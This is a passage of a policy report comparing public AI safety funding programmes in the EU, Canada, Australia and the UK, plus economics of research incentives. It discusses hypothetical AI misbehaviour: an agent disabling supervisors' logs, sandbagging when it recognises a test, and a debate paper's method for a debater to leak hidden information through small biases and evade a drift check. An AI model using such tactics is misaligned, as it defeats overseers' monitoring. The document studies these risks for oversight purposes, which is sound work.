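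The EU has no separate safety institute and no equivalent of Britain's Alignment Project. The AI Office represents it in the international network of safety institutes, and was one of three members that tested AI agents' cybersecurity skills for a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). More than 40 of the office's roughly 140 staff work in a unit called AI Safety. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists developing tools and benchmarks for evaluating models among the office's tasks, but not research on new ways to align them.

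The Office buys much of its technical work from outside, and its legal powers shape what it buys. It can demand a developer's technical documents under Article 91 of the Act and evaluate the model under Article 92. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the Office can also commission independent evaluations, for instance through the Act's Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 outside experts, according to CAIS (2026), an American non-profit that employs one of them. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability. To use any of these powers well, officials need to be able to tell how dangerous a model is.

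### The 2025 tender

In 2025 the Commission invited bids for "technical assistance for AI safety". According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, the contractors would help the AI Office build up its oversight ahead of the AI Act's enforcement deadlines.

The Commission split the tender into six lots, which organisations could bid for separately. Five cover what the Act calls systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The values below come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) and add up to the total the Commission first announced.

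| Lot | Subject | Value | Example of the risk or product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | A model helps somebody make a weapon |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | A model finds security holes for an attacker |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | A model deceives people or escapes their supervision |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | A model persuades people to act against their interests |
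| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | A widely used model discriminates against a group |
| 6 | Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | A system that runs agents through complex tasks in a browser or operating system |

SamuelK, who worked for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, complained that the same standard consultancies kept winning AI tenders because they knew the paperwork. That did not happen on at least two lots. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research, leads the team for the first lot, with SecureBio covering biological threats and SaferAI covering risk modelling (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). The Commission chose Technopolis Group for the sociotechnical lot, a policy consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models.

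The loss-of-control work also went to specialists. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* (2026) reports that METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI won contracts connected with it in late 2025. METR evaluates what AI agents can do, EquiStamp stress-tests models, and Epoch AI tracks developments in the field. Beth Barnes, who found the problem of obfuscated arguments in debate while at OpenAI, now runs METR.

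The pool of specialists is small. EquiStamp is also a subcontractor on the first lot, and FAR.AI is one on the fourth.

### What the loss-of-control contractors have to deliver

The tender notice, as copied on a Lithuanian website, lists the same tasks for all five risk lots and says their scope varies by lot. It gives no worked examples, but one might be an AI agent that maintains a company's servers. The fear is that the agent will switch off the logs its supervisors rely on.

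1. **A risk model, scenarios and thresholds.** The contractors run workshops with the AI Office and write down how the harm could come about. Here three things have to happen: the agent has some reason to avoid supervision, it is able to disable the logs, and nobody notices in time. The scenario is the story of one such case. The threshold is the point at which the Commission should worry, for example if the agent can disable the logs unnoticed in more than 1% of attempts.
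2. **New evaluation tools, private to the Commission.** One could be a simulated company network where testers tell the agent to get past the logging and count how often it succeeds.
3. **Existing public evaluations, fitted into the same framework.** A public benchmark of how well models administer servers says something about ability, but nothing about motive.
4. **A reference procedure and a reporting template.** Testers would have to record how many times they ran the agent, which tools it had and how hard they tried to bring out its full ability. Otherwise a low score might only mean that somebody gave up early.
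5. **Complex evaluations on demand.** These include red-teaming, in which skilled people try to make the model misbehave, and uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without its help. An uplift study suits weapons better than it suits loss of control, where the worry is what the agent does by itself.
6. **Regular briefings.** They cover new models, incidents, sources of risk, ways of reducing it, and better techniques for drawing out what a model can do.

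The risk model is the hardest of these to get right. Suppose the experts at the workshop put the chance of a motive at 10%, of sufficient ability at 50% and of nobody noticing at 20%. If the three are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. But an AI model that can disable logs is probably also good at hiding its actions. If the three tend to occur together, the chance could be as high as 10% with the same estimates. The 10% for motive is also close to a guess, since nobody has a reliable way to measure a model's hidden goals. According to the International AI Safety Report, as quoted by The Irish Times, experts disagree even on whether the most extreme outcomes are plausible.

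The evaluation tool has a firmer statistical basis. If the agent never disables the logs in 299 independent runs, the Commission can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%. This holds only if the agent was trying, because an agent that recognises the test and holds back would produce the same result. Bergemann and colleagues analysed this problem, known as sandbagging, for the Alignment Project.

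All six products help people assess models. None requires the contractors to train a safer model, and only the briefings cover ways to reduce risk.

#### What has come out so far

When the contractors announced their awards in early 2026, they described work still to be done. FAR.AI expects to work with the AI Office for three years, which would be until early 2029. Even then, the public may see little of the work, because the new evaluation tools are to stay private.

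In October 2025 the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, released six studies by outside scientists on how to classify general-purpose models and assess their computing power, capabilities and risks. The European Commission (2025) presents them as groundwork for the Act. The AI Office and the centre then co-wrote a paper in the journal *Science* which, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), asks how evaluations can give useful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. Stricter thresholds can increase that burden quickly. Lowering the threshold for the server agent from 1% to 0.1% would require about 3,000 clean runs instead of 299. If each run cost €20, the bill for one scenario and one model would rise from about €6,000 to €60,000.

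METR describes the EU contract as a small part of its income and does not accept funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. An organisation that has to run frontier models thousands of times probably cannot avoid this, but it means that a regulator's adviser depends on the goodwill of the companies it helps to regulate. Standards for outside evaluators were still unsettled in the summer of 2026. In June the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on how independent and how well qualified these evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

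### Horizon Europe's outcomes and deliverables

European money for new methods comes mainly from Horizon Europe, a research programme that funds work on trustworthy AI among many other subjects. The airport example near the start of this report comes from the programme's application form. The funder makes some of the promises, and the researchers make the others.

The Commission writes "expected outcomes" into each call for proposals. These outcomes often concern a whole industry, and a project only has to contribute to them. Applicants explain how their project would contribute, and reviewers score the explanation under "impact". The other two criteria are the excellence of the science and the quality of the plan.

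Suppose a call listed "AI systems that people can supervise reliably" as an expected outcome, and the invented debate team applied. No two-year project could deliver that. What the team would undertake to hand over is a numbered list, in which the first digit refers to a part of the project called a work package:

| Number | Deliverable | Type | Due | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1.1 | Plan for managing data | Report | Month 6 | Public |
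| D2.1 | 1,000 biology questions with verified answers | Dataset | Month 9 | Public |
| D2.2 | Debate software | Software | Month 12 | Public |
| D3.1 | Results of a trial with 200 judges | Report | Month 20 | Public |
| D3.2 | Ways a dishonest debater can fool the judges | Report | Month 22 | Restricted |

Horizon Europe pays a growing share of its grants as lump sums, which depend on completing each work package rather than on a successful result. A completed trial of debate as a safety method would therefore earn the full payment even if the method failed. This makes an "expected outcome" a poor guide to what the EU is paying for under these grants.

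Digital Europe, another EU funding programme, uses similar vocabulary for its grants. One of its calls, EU Grants' *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), puts objectives, scope and outcomes under a single heading.

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, shows what "safe" tends to mean in a Horizon Europe project. It is a network of research groups coordinated by CISPA, a German centre for information security. It mainly studies how to guarantee that a system is robust, protect privacy when several organisations train a model together, and involve humans in decisions. For a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, ELSA's researchers asked other teams to train a model to answer questions about scanned invoices without revealing whose invoices it had learned from. A bank or hospital could use a good solution, but a model that keeps every invoice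 confidential may still pursue a goal its developers never intended, and most of ELSA's agenda does not address that kind of failure.

### What enforcement needs from research

A research funder can be satisfied with a new method that has worked once in one laboratory, but a regulator has little use for it until other people have repeated it and measured how often it goes wrong.

Many scientific fields would accept a published experiment with a 5% error rate. If the AI Office used a test that wrongly flagged 5% of safe models, and applied it to 20 safe models, it should expect to accuse one developer unfairly on average, and the chance of at least one false accusation would be 64%. An accused developer could challenge the finding legally, and officials would need to show that they had followed the same procedure for every company. A reporting template would help them do this, so it may be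 among the most useful items in the tender, even though it is the most routine.

Officials also need answers sooner than a doctoral student does, who can spend three years finding out why a model deceives people. An official who has just read about a dangerous new model needs an answer while restricting that model is still worthwhile.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announced about 40 enforcement posts for 2027, if the budget allows. Technology specialists would build and run evaluations, and investigate possible infringements alongside lawyers. Alignment is one of many areas of expertise that would qualify a candidate, along with skills such as auditing and computer security. Contracts last one year at first and can be extended to six in total, which offers little job security to people whom AI companies would also like to hire. The Commission recruits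 from the same market as the member states' governments. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, has warned that those governments are losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies, as the Future of Life Institute reported in 2025.

### Whether a regulator should stop at evaluation

There is a good case for the AI Office to buy tests rather than research on alignment methods. The Office cannot retrain a company's model and has no particular expertise in choosing between rival theories of alignment, but it can find out whether a model crosses a set threshold. Developers have commercial reasons not to look too hard for faults in their own products, so independent tests are likely to be in short supply unless a public body pays for them. Tests also suit a contract, because the buyer can specify a simulated network or a report in advance. A credible threshold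 might also do more for alignment than a grant would. If failing a test could keep a model off the European market, its developer would have a strong reason to pay for research that would help it pass.

That last argument holds only if passing the test and being safe are much the same thing. If a model can pass without being safe, pressure to pass makes matters worse, since the easiest way to pass may be to train a model that behaves well in anything resembling an evaluation. Keeping the tests private helps against memorised answers but does little against a model that can recognise an artificial situation it has never seen before.

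The Commission's remedies have a similar weakness. Suppose the server agent disables its logs in 3% of runs, well above the invented threshold. Under Article 93 the Commission can ask for mitigation, but this works only if someone has developed an effective one. If nobody has, officials can restrict the model or accept the developer's assurance that its latest patch is enough. They would be judging that assurance with tools designed to find the fault, which may not show whether training has removed it or hidden it. A regulator that buys only measurements therefore relies on other people's alignment research both for the fix and for a reason to believe the measurement.

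Much of that research currently comes from AI companies, mostly American, and from funders outside the EU. Work at Germany's ELLIS Institute on detecting test awareness is about as close as research gets to what the AI Office needs. A grant from Britain's Alignment Project funds that work.

The tender is still defensible, since nine million euros would have been small for an alignment fund and the Office needed tests before its powers took effect. The stronger complaint is that the EU has not set up a research programme alongside it. The whole loss-of-control lot is worth less than a tenth of the Alignment Project's first round. A Horizon Europe call on detecting hidden goals, for example, would not need to produce results that stand up in court. Its results could be public from the start, and the AI Office could later turn the ones that worked into private tests.

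## Canada's and Australia's safety institutes

Canada spends more than half of its safety institute's money on the kind of research programme the EU lacks. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the ministry that houses the institute, has an agreement with the research organisation CIFAR that accounts for C$27 million of the institute's C$50 million. The agreement runs from November 2024 to March 2029.

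In its record of the agreement, the ministry expects researchers to develop knowledge, skills and infrastructure, institutions to work together, policymakers to receive "AI Safety knowledge resources", and Canada to train and keep skilled people. A competent research programme would almost certainly deliver these results, and could do so without making any AI system safer.

*Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that the programme's directors planned to start with known and emerging risks and leave the longer-term risk to human survival for later, so alignment was not the first priority either.

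### CIFAR's grants and their terms

CIFAR has announced four sets of awards. Catalyst grants are small and meant for risky ideas, while Solution Networks bring researchers together for longer.

| Awards | Projects | Money | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst, June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 each for one year | Mostly technical, from disinformation to chemistry labs run by AI |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | About C$1.4 million in total | Fake evidence in court; AI that handles dialects badly |
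| Alignment Project, February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 each for one year | Alignment |
| Catalyst, March 2026 | 8 | Over C$1 million in total | Social sciences and humanities |

The figure for the networks is the C$2.4 million that *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) gives for 2025, minus the Catalyst grants. By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had awarded a little over C$4 million in total, about 15% of its budget, and nearly a third of the agreement's term had passed.

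CIFAR's social science grants have light terms. The call for proposals, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), asked for up to seven pages covering objectives, methods, expected outcomes and milestones, but did not tie payment to the milestones. Winners report after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing, and they present their findings to the programme's research council and at an annual meeting.

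Potential impact on society counted for 35% of an application's score, and feasibility for 15%. This scoring rewards applicants for describing outcomes they don't control, although their reports only have to cover their findings and the effect those findings had.

Davidson highlights three projects from the programme's first annual review. One team is building a tool to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns, and another is studying the risks of companion chatbots. In the third project, now finished, the Vector Institute in Toronto assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models. All three could be useful, but none is mainly about alignment.

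In the institute's other research stream, at the National Research Council, 13 projects had started when the Canadian government prepared its briefing for the minister. Their subjects include deepfake detection, robot safety and the risks of AI agents. The institute has also published a research agenda on AI-generated content with Australia, and contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to joint tests of AI models.

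### The Canadian alignment projects

Three of the first ten Catalyst projects deal with alignment or something close to it. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, describes their aims:

- Gillian Hadfield, who works on how societies make and enforce rules, will use debate to assess and improve AI agents' reasoning about social norms.
- Yoshua Bengio will train AI to find the hidden reasons behind what people and AI systems say, with the aim of building a monitor for AI agents.
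- Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto will turn descriptions of desired behaviour into rules that people can read and software can check.

The Alignment Project includes four Canadian projects, on groups of agents, corrective training, simulated physics data and rare failures, which bring the total to seven. The 2026 Catalyst grants may add more, since the call for proposals included work on what "value alignment" means in different cultures.

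#### From McIlraith's grant to a rule checker

McIlraith's project has the clearest published result. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges a CIFAR Catalyst grant without naming the project, but McIlraith is a co-author and the subject fits. The paper also acknowledges several other funders, including Canada's signals intelligence agency, so CIFAR's C$100,000 probably paid for only part of the work.

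Companies usually control an AI agent by giving it a long list of written instructions. The basic instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 run to 3,685 words, and the tools built around a model can bring the total above 15,000. Models follow such lists imperfectly. In one experiment that Pitis and colleagues cite, the share of instructions followed fell from above 90% with one instruction to below 60% with six.

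The team built a small model that checks another model's work against each rule separately, so adding a new rule never changes the verdict on an old one. It processes the conversation once, then outputs "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each rule, which is phrased as a question. The version with 4 billion parameters can check 1,000 rules against a conversation of about 4,000 tokens in 1.8 seconds on one high-end chip, so a company could run it while the other model is working.

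On a public test of 543 conversations, each with about 14 rules, the checker had an F1 score of 0.885. F1 is high only if a system catches most violations and raises few false alarms. DynaGuard, a specialised model twice the checker's size, scored 0.731. A general model with 26 billion parameters scored 0.922 on its own and 0.946 when the small checker first gave it the three rules most likely to have been broken.

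Real conversations were harder for the trained checkers of this size. On 50 recorded calls about insurance benefits, they approved between 19% and 26% of the actual violations, usually with high confidence. Sending doubtful cases to a person would therefore catch few of these errors.

As a monitoring tool, this is level-two work on the four-level scale, but it is closer to control than to alignment. A misaligned agent might break no written rule, or might hide its actions from the record the checker reads. Pitis and colleagues have not tested the checker on agents trained to get past it, and they recommend it for monitoring rather than as the only safeguard.

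The result also covers only part of the original plan. CIFAR had said the project might build, for example, a system that extracts formal rules from a training manual. Someone must turn the rules into simple questions before the checker can use them. The team relied largely on existing language models for that step in its tests, and it leaves a general method for later.

#### Learning the rules of a group

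Hadfield co-wrote a paper close to the theme of her project, though it is not clear whether the Catalyst grant helped pay for it. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a small AI model debate difficult exam questions with two others that followed a secret, deliberately silly rule, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". If the first model broke the rule, the other two answered "No response." and it lost the benefit of their reasoning.

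The newcomer did not learn the rule by remembering the last ten debates, even when the researchers replaced it with a much stronger model. Adding a component designed to work out the rule helped, but the newcomer then also copied the others' meaningless habits, and kept doing so when the researchers penalised it. It had learned to imitate the group without learning which behaviour the group enforced. This is useful evidence for the "assess" half of Hadfield's aim, and it suggests that the "improve" half will be difficult.

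### An Australian paper on honest debate

Australia's institute also supports alignment research at home. It collaborated with three researchers at CSIRO, the national science agency, and the institute's parent department helped fund them. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) ask whether an AI system could win a debate honestly and still use the debate to pursue a hidden aim.

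Suppose two AI systems debate whether a bridge is unsafe, and the judge correctly decides that it is. Neither debater lied, but the winner selected true evidence that would also make the judge think the owner had neglected maintenance. The judge came away with that impression even though maintenance was never debated.

#### The model and the main result

Holland and colleagues give a debater the goal of winning and a second, hidden aim. The debater looks for the strategy that best serves both while keeping its chance of winning above an acceptable level. In their main example, the hidden aim is to reveal the answer to a second yes-or-no question, such as whether the owner neglected the bridge.

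They study an existing form of debate about a long calculation in which some steps depend on chance or human judgement:

1. Alice claims that the calculation will probably end in "yes". For each step, Alice states the probability that the result is 1 rather than 0.
2. Bob checks this number and can challenge it. The judge then samples the step many times and rules against Alice if the number is too far out.
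3. If Bob does not challenge, a random draw based on Alice's number decides the step, and the debate moves on.
4. If Bob never challenges, the judge accepts the result of the last step.

The judge has to allow some error, because both sides estimate the probabilities from samples. Alice can exploit this by adding a small amount, *Δ*, to every estimate if the owner neglected the bridge, and subtracting it if not. The allowed error depends on *d*, which is larger when small errors affect the final answer more. If *Δ* is below 1/(16*d*), Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the calculation ends in "yes".

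Over *T* rounds, the information revealed about the hidden question is at least proportional to

*h* × min(1, *Δ*²*T*)

Here *h* is the initial uncertainty about the answer, in bits. Tossing a slightly unfair coin works in much the same way. If you know the coin lands heads either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, you learn almost nothing from one toss about which it is. After a million tosses, you would expect either 501,000 or 499,000 heads, a difference that is easy to see.

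The numbers in the proof make this trick slow. The smallest possible *d* is 150, so *Δ* has to be below 1/2,400, and *Δ*²*T* reaches 1 only after nearly six million rounds. Choosing between pieces of evidence could reveal much more at a time. In another of the paper's examples, a program has to find any valid entry in a database, and one half of the database holds three quarters of the valid entries. Whichever entry the program returns is correct, but anyone who uses it to guess which half has more valid entries will be right 75% of the time.

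#### A partial fix

Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob also challenge a persistent drift, where Alice's numbers have been too high or too low on average over the last *W* rounds. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. If Alice shifts every number by 1/(*d*√*W*) or more, her chance of winning falls to at most 1 in 150.

Once *W* is above 256, the check starts to catch biases that could previously escape detection. With a window of 10,000 rounds, it catches any bias above about a sixth of the old limit. But the judge has to sample every round in the window to settle a challenge, which weakens the appeal of debate, since debate is attractive mainly because the judge can avoid checking most of the work.

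Alice could also evade the check. If the owner neglected the bridge, Alice could raise the odd-numbered rounds and lower the even-numbered ones; otherwise, Alice could do the reverse. The average drift would be close to zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message. Holland and colleagues say their fix limits only the strategy they studied and does not keep the transcript free of hidden information.

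#### What it means for supervising AI

The paper matters for the debate safety case because it shows that an exchange can be unsafe even when the verdict is correct and the statements are accurate. It does not show that debate produces wrong verdicts. If a later agent reads the debate transcripts, for example as training data, a hidden message in them could survive even though the datacentre is reset between runs. A developer would have to restrict which people and systems can read the transcripts, or show that any hidden messages are too short to matter.

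The evidence on persuasion is weaker. The theorem measures how much information a transcript contains, and no human judge would notice a shift of 0.04 percentage points. Researchers could test whether debaters can influence people as the bridge example suggests by letting the debaters choose their own evidence, then asking the judges about a question that was not debated. Until then, the result is a level-one finding, though useful to anyone designing a debate system.

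### Joining the Alignment Project as a small funder

Both countries also put money into Britain's Alignment Project. Canada promised up to C$1 million, about 2% of the £27 million fund. It would struggle to run an international competition for alignment research on that amount alone. By joining, Canada gained access to AISI's research agenda, reviewers and large pool of applicants. Canadian winners also get expert support and computing power. Amazon contributed cloud credits worth up to £5 million to the fund as a whole.

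Canada kept some control over who received its money. Its contribution was "specifically" for Canadian research, according to *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025). This makes it easier to tell taxpayers what they paid for, but it gives up one of the main benefits of pooled funding, the ability to fund the best proposal wherever it comes from.

A small funder has less control over what the teams deliver, because AISI wrote the agenda and set most of the terms. Partners had some say over scoring and publication, but a small funder could not make the fund continue. When AISI did not open a second round in 2026, its partners also lost the fund as a route to new alignment projects.

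Canada's own budget may also limit how long the work lasts. The four projects cost C$660,000 in their first year, which leaves C$340,000 of the promised C$1 million. Unless CIFAR finds more money, only two of them can continue for a second year at the same rate.

So far Canada has reported its contribution, the names of the four project leaders, the size of their grants and what they plan to study. Brooks gives no milestones for the projects, and in February it was too early for findings. CIFAR could ask the four teams for the same reports and presentations it requires of Catalyst grant holders, and could also publish the reports.

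Australia's share is harder to trace. The UK AI Security Institute named the Australian institute as a new partner in February 2026 but did not say how much Australia was contributing or whether the money was for Australian teams. If the money was not reserved for particular projects, Australia can claim only a small part of the credit for each of the 60.

A small funder can still benefit from research it did not choose. Holland and colleagues suggest that the mechanism design work by Bergemann and colleagues, which the Alignment Project funded, might help discourage debaters from pursuing hidden aims. Australian researchers could use that paper whether or not Australia had helped fund it.

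## How the deliverables compare and how well they fit the need

By late 2026, no public result from these programmes was above level two (a method tested on realistic models) on the four-level scale. The last column of the table shows each programme's rating, based on its best public result.

| Programme | Typical deliverable | Who judges it | What payment depends on | Public reports | Highest level |
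|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK) | Papers, code and experiments | The fund's own staff | Monthly milestone reports | No commitment to publish | 2 |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | Theory, software and proofs | ARIA; paid attackers in cybersecurity | Staying useful at regular reviews | Plans, but apparently not team reports | 1 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | Research supporting a claim about safety | The National Science Foundation | Filing annual reports | Short summaries only | 1 |
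| CAISI, since renamed CAISSI (US) | Model tests and guidelines | The centre itself | Its annual budget | Guidelines and some tests | 1 |
| Artificial Intelligence Quantified (US) | Theories that predict what a model can do | Separate evaluation teams and DARPA | Usually, progress through phases | Papers | 1 |
| AI Office tender (EU) | Risk models, private tests and briefings | The AI Office | Supplying the specified products | Tests stay private | None yet |
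| CIFAR grants (Canada) | Papers and tools | CIFAR and its research council | Not tied to milestones in its published call | An annual review | 2 |
| AI Safety Institute (Australia) | Assessments and papers | The institute and its department | A four-year budget | Some papers | 1 |

The scale undervalues some useful work, such as a safe robot controller or a good guideline on testing. Time also affects the comparison, because the Alignment Project's teams have had less than ten months, while the first National Science Foundation (NSF) projects have had three years.

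Even the two level-two results are some way from what the funds were set up to find. One showed that a small amount of later training can undo alignment midtraining, an existing method. The other is a small model that checks whether an AI agent follows written rules. Both are useful, but none of the programmes has yet published a new method that gives a realistic model the goals its developers intend.

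Payment rarely depends on what a team discovers. The funder usually judges the work it pays for. Only ARIA's cybersecurity projects and DARPA's programme pay a separate team to look for faults in the work, and both ask for claims precise enough for that team to challenge.

It is unclear whether strict terms produce better results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pays monthly against milestones, while CIFAR asks for little more than reports, and each has one result at level two. Two results are far too few for a comparison, and CIFAR probably paid for only part of its own.

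### Research that cannot promise a result

Perhaps early research normally produces papers and trained people, and these are the right things to fund. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) supports this view.

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a grant covering three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but thought the third, changing chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of success. The NIH gave him the money but strongly advised him to drop the third project.

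Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway. He has said the funding would have ended abruptly if he had not had strong results in time. He had them within four years, and the reviewers who renewed the grant wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007.

A funder that insisted on a likely result would have rejected the best of the three projects. Alignment research is at least as uncertain, and the founders of the non-profit Resolution accept this about their own work.

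But Capecchi could say exactly what he was trying to do, even though he could not promise it would work. Alignment researchers can often do the same, as AISI's list of gaps in the debate safety case shows. The difficulty of early research is a good reason not to demand success by month 18, but it does not explain why a fund would fail to state which gap a project is meant to fill or what result would show that an idea was wrong.

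The story is also a single case, and people remember it because the gamble succeeded. Economists have tested more systematically whether lenient terms lead to better research.

### How payment terms shape research

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models the choice between a familiar method and an untried one. The untried method is less likely to work at first, but trying it shows whether it is worth using again.

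Suppose a research team has two years and gets one result a year, good or bad. Its standard method produces a good result half the time. A new method is equally likely to work 80% of the time or never, so its chance of success in the first year is only 40%. If it succeeds, the team knows that the new method works 80% of the time and uses it again. If it fails, the team goes back to the standard method.

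The table shows how many good results the team can expect to be rewarded for under three sets of terms.

| Terms | Standard method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward for a good result in either year | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| The same reward, but the grant ends after a bad first year | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| A reward only for a good result in the second year | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The new method is slightly better over two years, so a funder should want the team to try it. But the threat of losing the grant makes the standard method the better choice for the team. If the funder ignores first-year results and rewards second-year results, the new method becomes clearly more attractive to the team.

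This example leaves out the cost of effort, which is central to Manso's full model. In that model, a funder best encourages new ideas by tolerating or even rewarding early failure and paying well for later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds should earn more than someone who does the reverse. The funder also has to commit to these terms in advance, because after a bad first year it will be tempted to stop funding the work. People also need prompt feedback so that they don't waste time on a hopeless idea.

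The threat of termination discourages people from trying new things, but it also discourages them from doing nothing, and which effect is stronger depends on the case. Manso therefore does not conclude that funders should never stop a project.

In a laboratory experiment, Ederer and Manso had people run an imaginary lemonade stand under different pay schemes. One group received a fixed wage, another a share of all profits, and a third a share of the profits from the second half only. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that 80% of the third group ended with the best location, compared with 60% of the fixed-wage group and 40% of the group that shared all profits. The ranking fits the theory, though placing a lemonade stand is a much shorter and easier task than alignment research.

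#### Evidence from biology

The best evidence from real science is a study by Azoulay and colleagues that compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, with similar scientists who relied mainly on NIH grants.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute usually appointed a scientist for five years, reviewed them leniently the first time, and let them change direction whenever they liked. Anyone it dropped received two more years of funding while they looked for other money. A standard NIH grant, by contrast, paid for a particular project, often for three years, and the money stopped if the NIH did not renew the grant.

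The Howard Hughes group had 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995, and the comparison group had 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. Azoulay and colleagues removed 49 people who had no good match in the other group. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Howard Hughes scientists and compared how each group's output changed over time.

The preferred estimate is that a Howard Hughes appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% in the field by 96%. The Howard Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least successful paper from before the appointment. This suggests that they were taking bigger risks, since we would not expect more failures if the charity had merely picked better scientists.

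The two groups produced similar numbers of papers for about three years, and the benefits appeared only after four or five.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute tolerated failure only for a limited time. It dropped about 16% of its scientists after their first term and 28% of those remaining after their second. Scientists' recent papers made no clear difference to whether it kept them after the first term, but a large difference after the second. This is close to what Manso recommends.

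There are several reasons not to take the 96% at face value:

- **Selection.** Howard Hughes did not choose its scientists at random. Before their appointment they already had an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Weighting can correct for differences the researchers could measure, but the selection panel may have spotted people who were about to do their best work anyway.
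- **Money.** The Howard Hughes scientists had larger budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar.
- **Several terms at once.** The study compares whole packages, so it cannot separate the effect of a longer grant from that of better feedback or more freedom.
- **Scale.** These were exceptional scientists, and eminent reviewers spent a lot of time on them. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that a much larger programme could keep up the quality of that feedback.

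They also say that their results are not a criticism of the NIH. A public agency has to spread money across many institutions, and it can defend a choice of projects to legislators more easily than a choice of people.

#### Grants paid monthly

The study offers little evidence about monthly payment itself. Risk-taking depends on what triggers the payment. A team paid for running an experiment still gets paid if the result is negative, while a team that has promised a positive result faces conditions similar to those in the second row of the table.

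AISI's terms already include tolerance of scientific failure and regular feedback, as the theory recommends, but they lack the reward for later success that it also recommends. AISI did not open a second round in 2026, so a team with an excellent result had no prospect of a larger grant from the same fund.

AISI could have offered that reward from the start. Its £27 million paid for 60 projects, at an average of £450,000 each. It could instead have held back £9 million, funded 40 teams, and promised the best 20 a second grant of the same size. Twenty fewer ideas would have been funded, but the remaining teams would have had a reason to attempt something that might look bad after a year.

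Grant length is a harder problem. The Alignment Project's longest recommended grant is two years, less than half the time the benefits of Howard Hughes funding took to show. But Resolution warns that superintelligence may arrive "in the next few years". If it does, a ten-year programme could produce excellent research too late to use.

British MPs raised the same question about ARIA in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, worried that a team doing radical work might only just have its equipment working after three years. Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, replied that the ideas behind a programme become outdated in three to five years, and that ARIA could follow a good programme with another. Matt Clifford, the chair, added that ARIA had failed if nobody else wanted to fund the work by then, but Gardner said this did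 not reassure her.

ARIA also stops individual projects early. Gur told the committee that programme directors review every project each quarter, and that one had moved to close two projects within about six months. This makes sense if the supply of proposals is fixed, because the money can go to better ones. But researchers choose what to propose partly by guessing what will survive a review, so frequent reviews will deter some people with slow, unusual ideas from applying.

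### What funders can count

Public bodies may ask for papers and reports because those are easy to check. An official can confirm in a minute that a paper exists, but finding out whether it makes a dangerous AI model less likely could take years and require expertise the official does not have.

This could distort the research as well as the reporting. Manso cites the standard economic result that if an employer pays more for one task, workers shift their attention away from others. A team whose next payment depends on a milestone report has a reason to write a good report and to choose milestones it knows it can meet.

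ARIA is a good test of this explanation because Parliament gave it unusual freedom. The law that created ARIA allows for a high risk of failure. ARIA is also exempt from freedom of information requests and does not need the Treasury's approval for each programme. If fear of officials were the only reason that public bodies count things, ARIA should count fewer things than most of them do.

ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) measures the year against three objectives, all of which ARIA could meet without any of its research succeeding. The first was to launch seven programmes, and ARIA launched eight. The second was to set up ways of managing projects, and ARIA reports that it responded to 96% of quarterly reports within 30 working days. The third was to run its operations well as it grew.

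ARIA is three years old, so it can hardly be expected to have transformed many industries, and it has introduced an annual evaluation of each programme. It also doesn't treat spending its whole budget as a measure of success, as is common. In 2025–26 it spent £152 million of the £184 million it was allowed, and said it adjusts funding as evidence comes in.

The NSF's experience is better evidence against this explanation. Its safety programme demanded precise claims that are difficult to assess, but the published work has still mostly been theory and small experiments.

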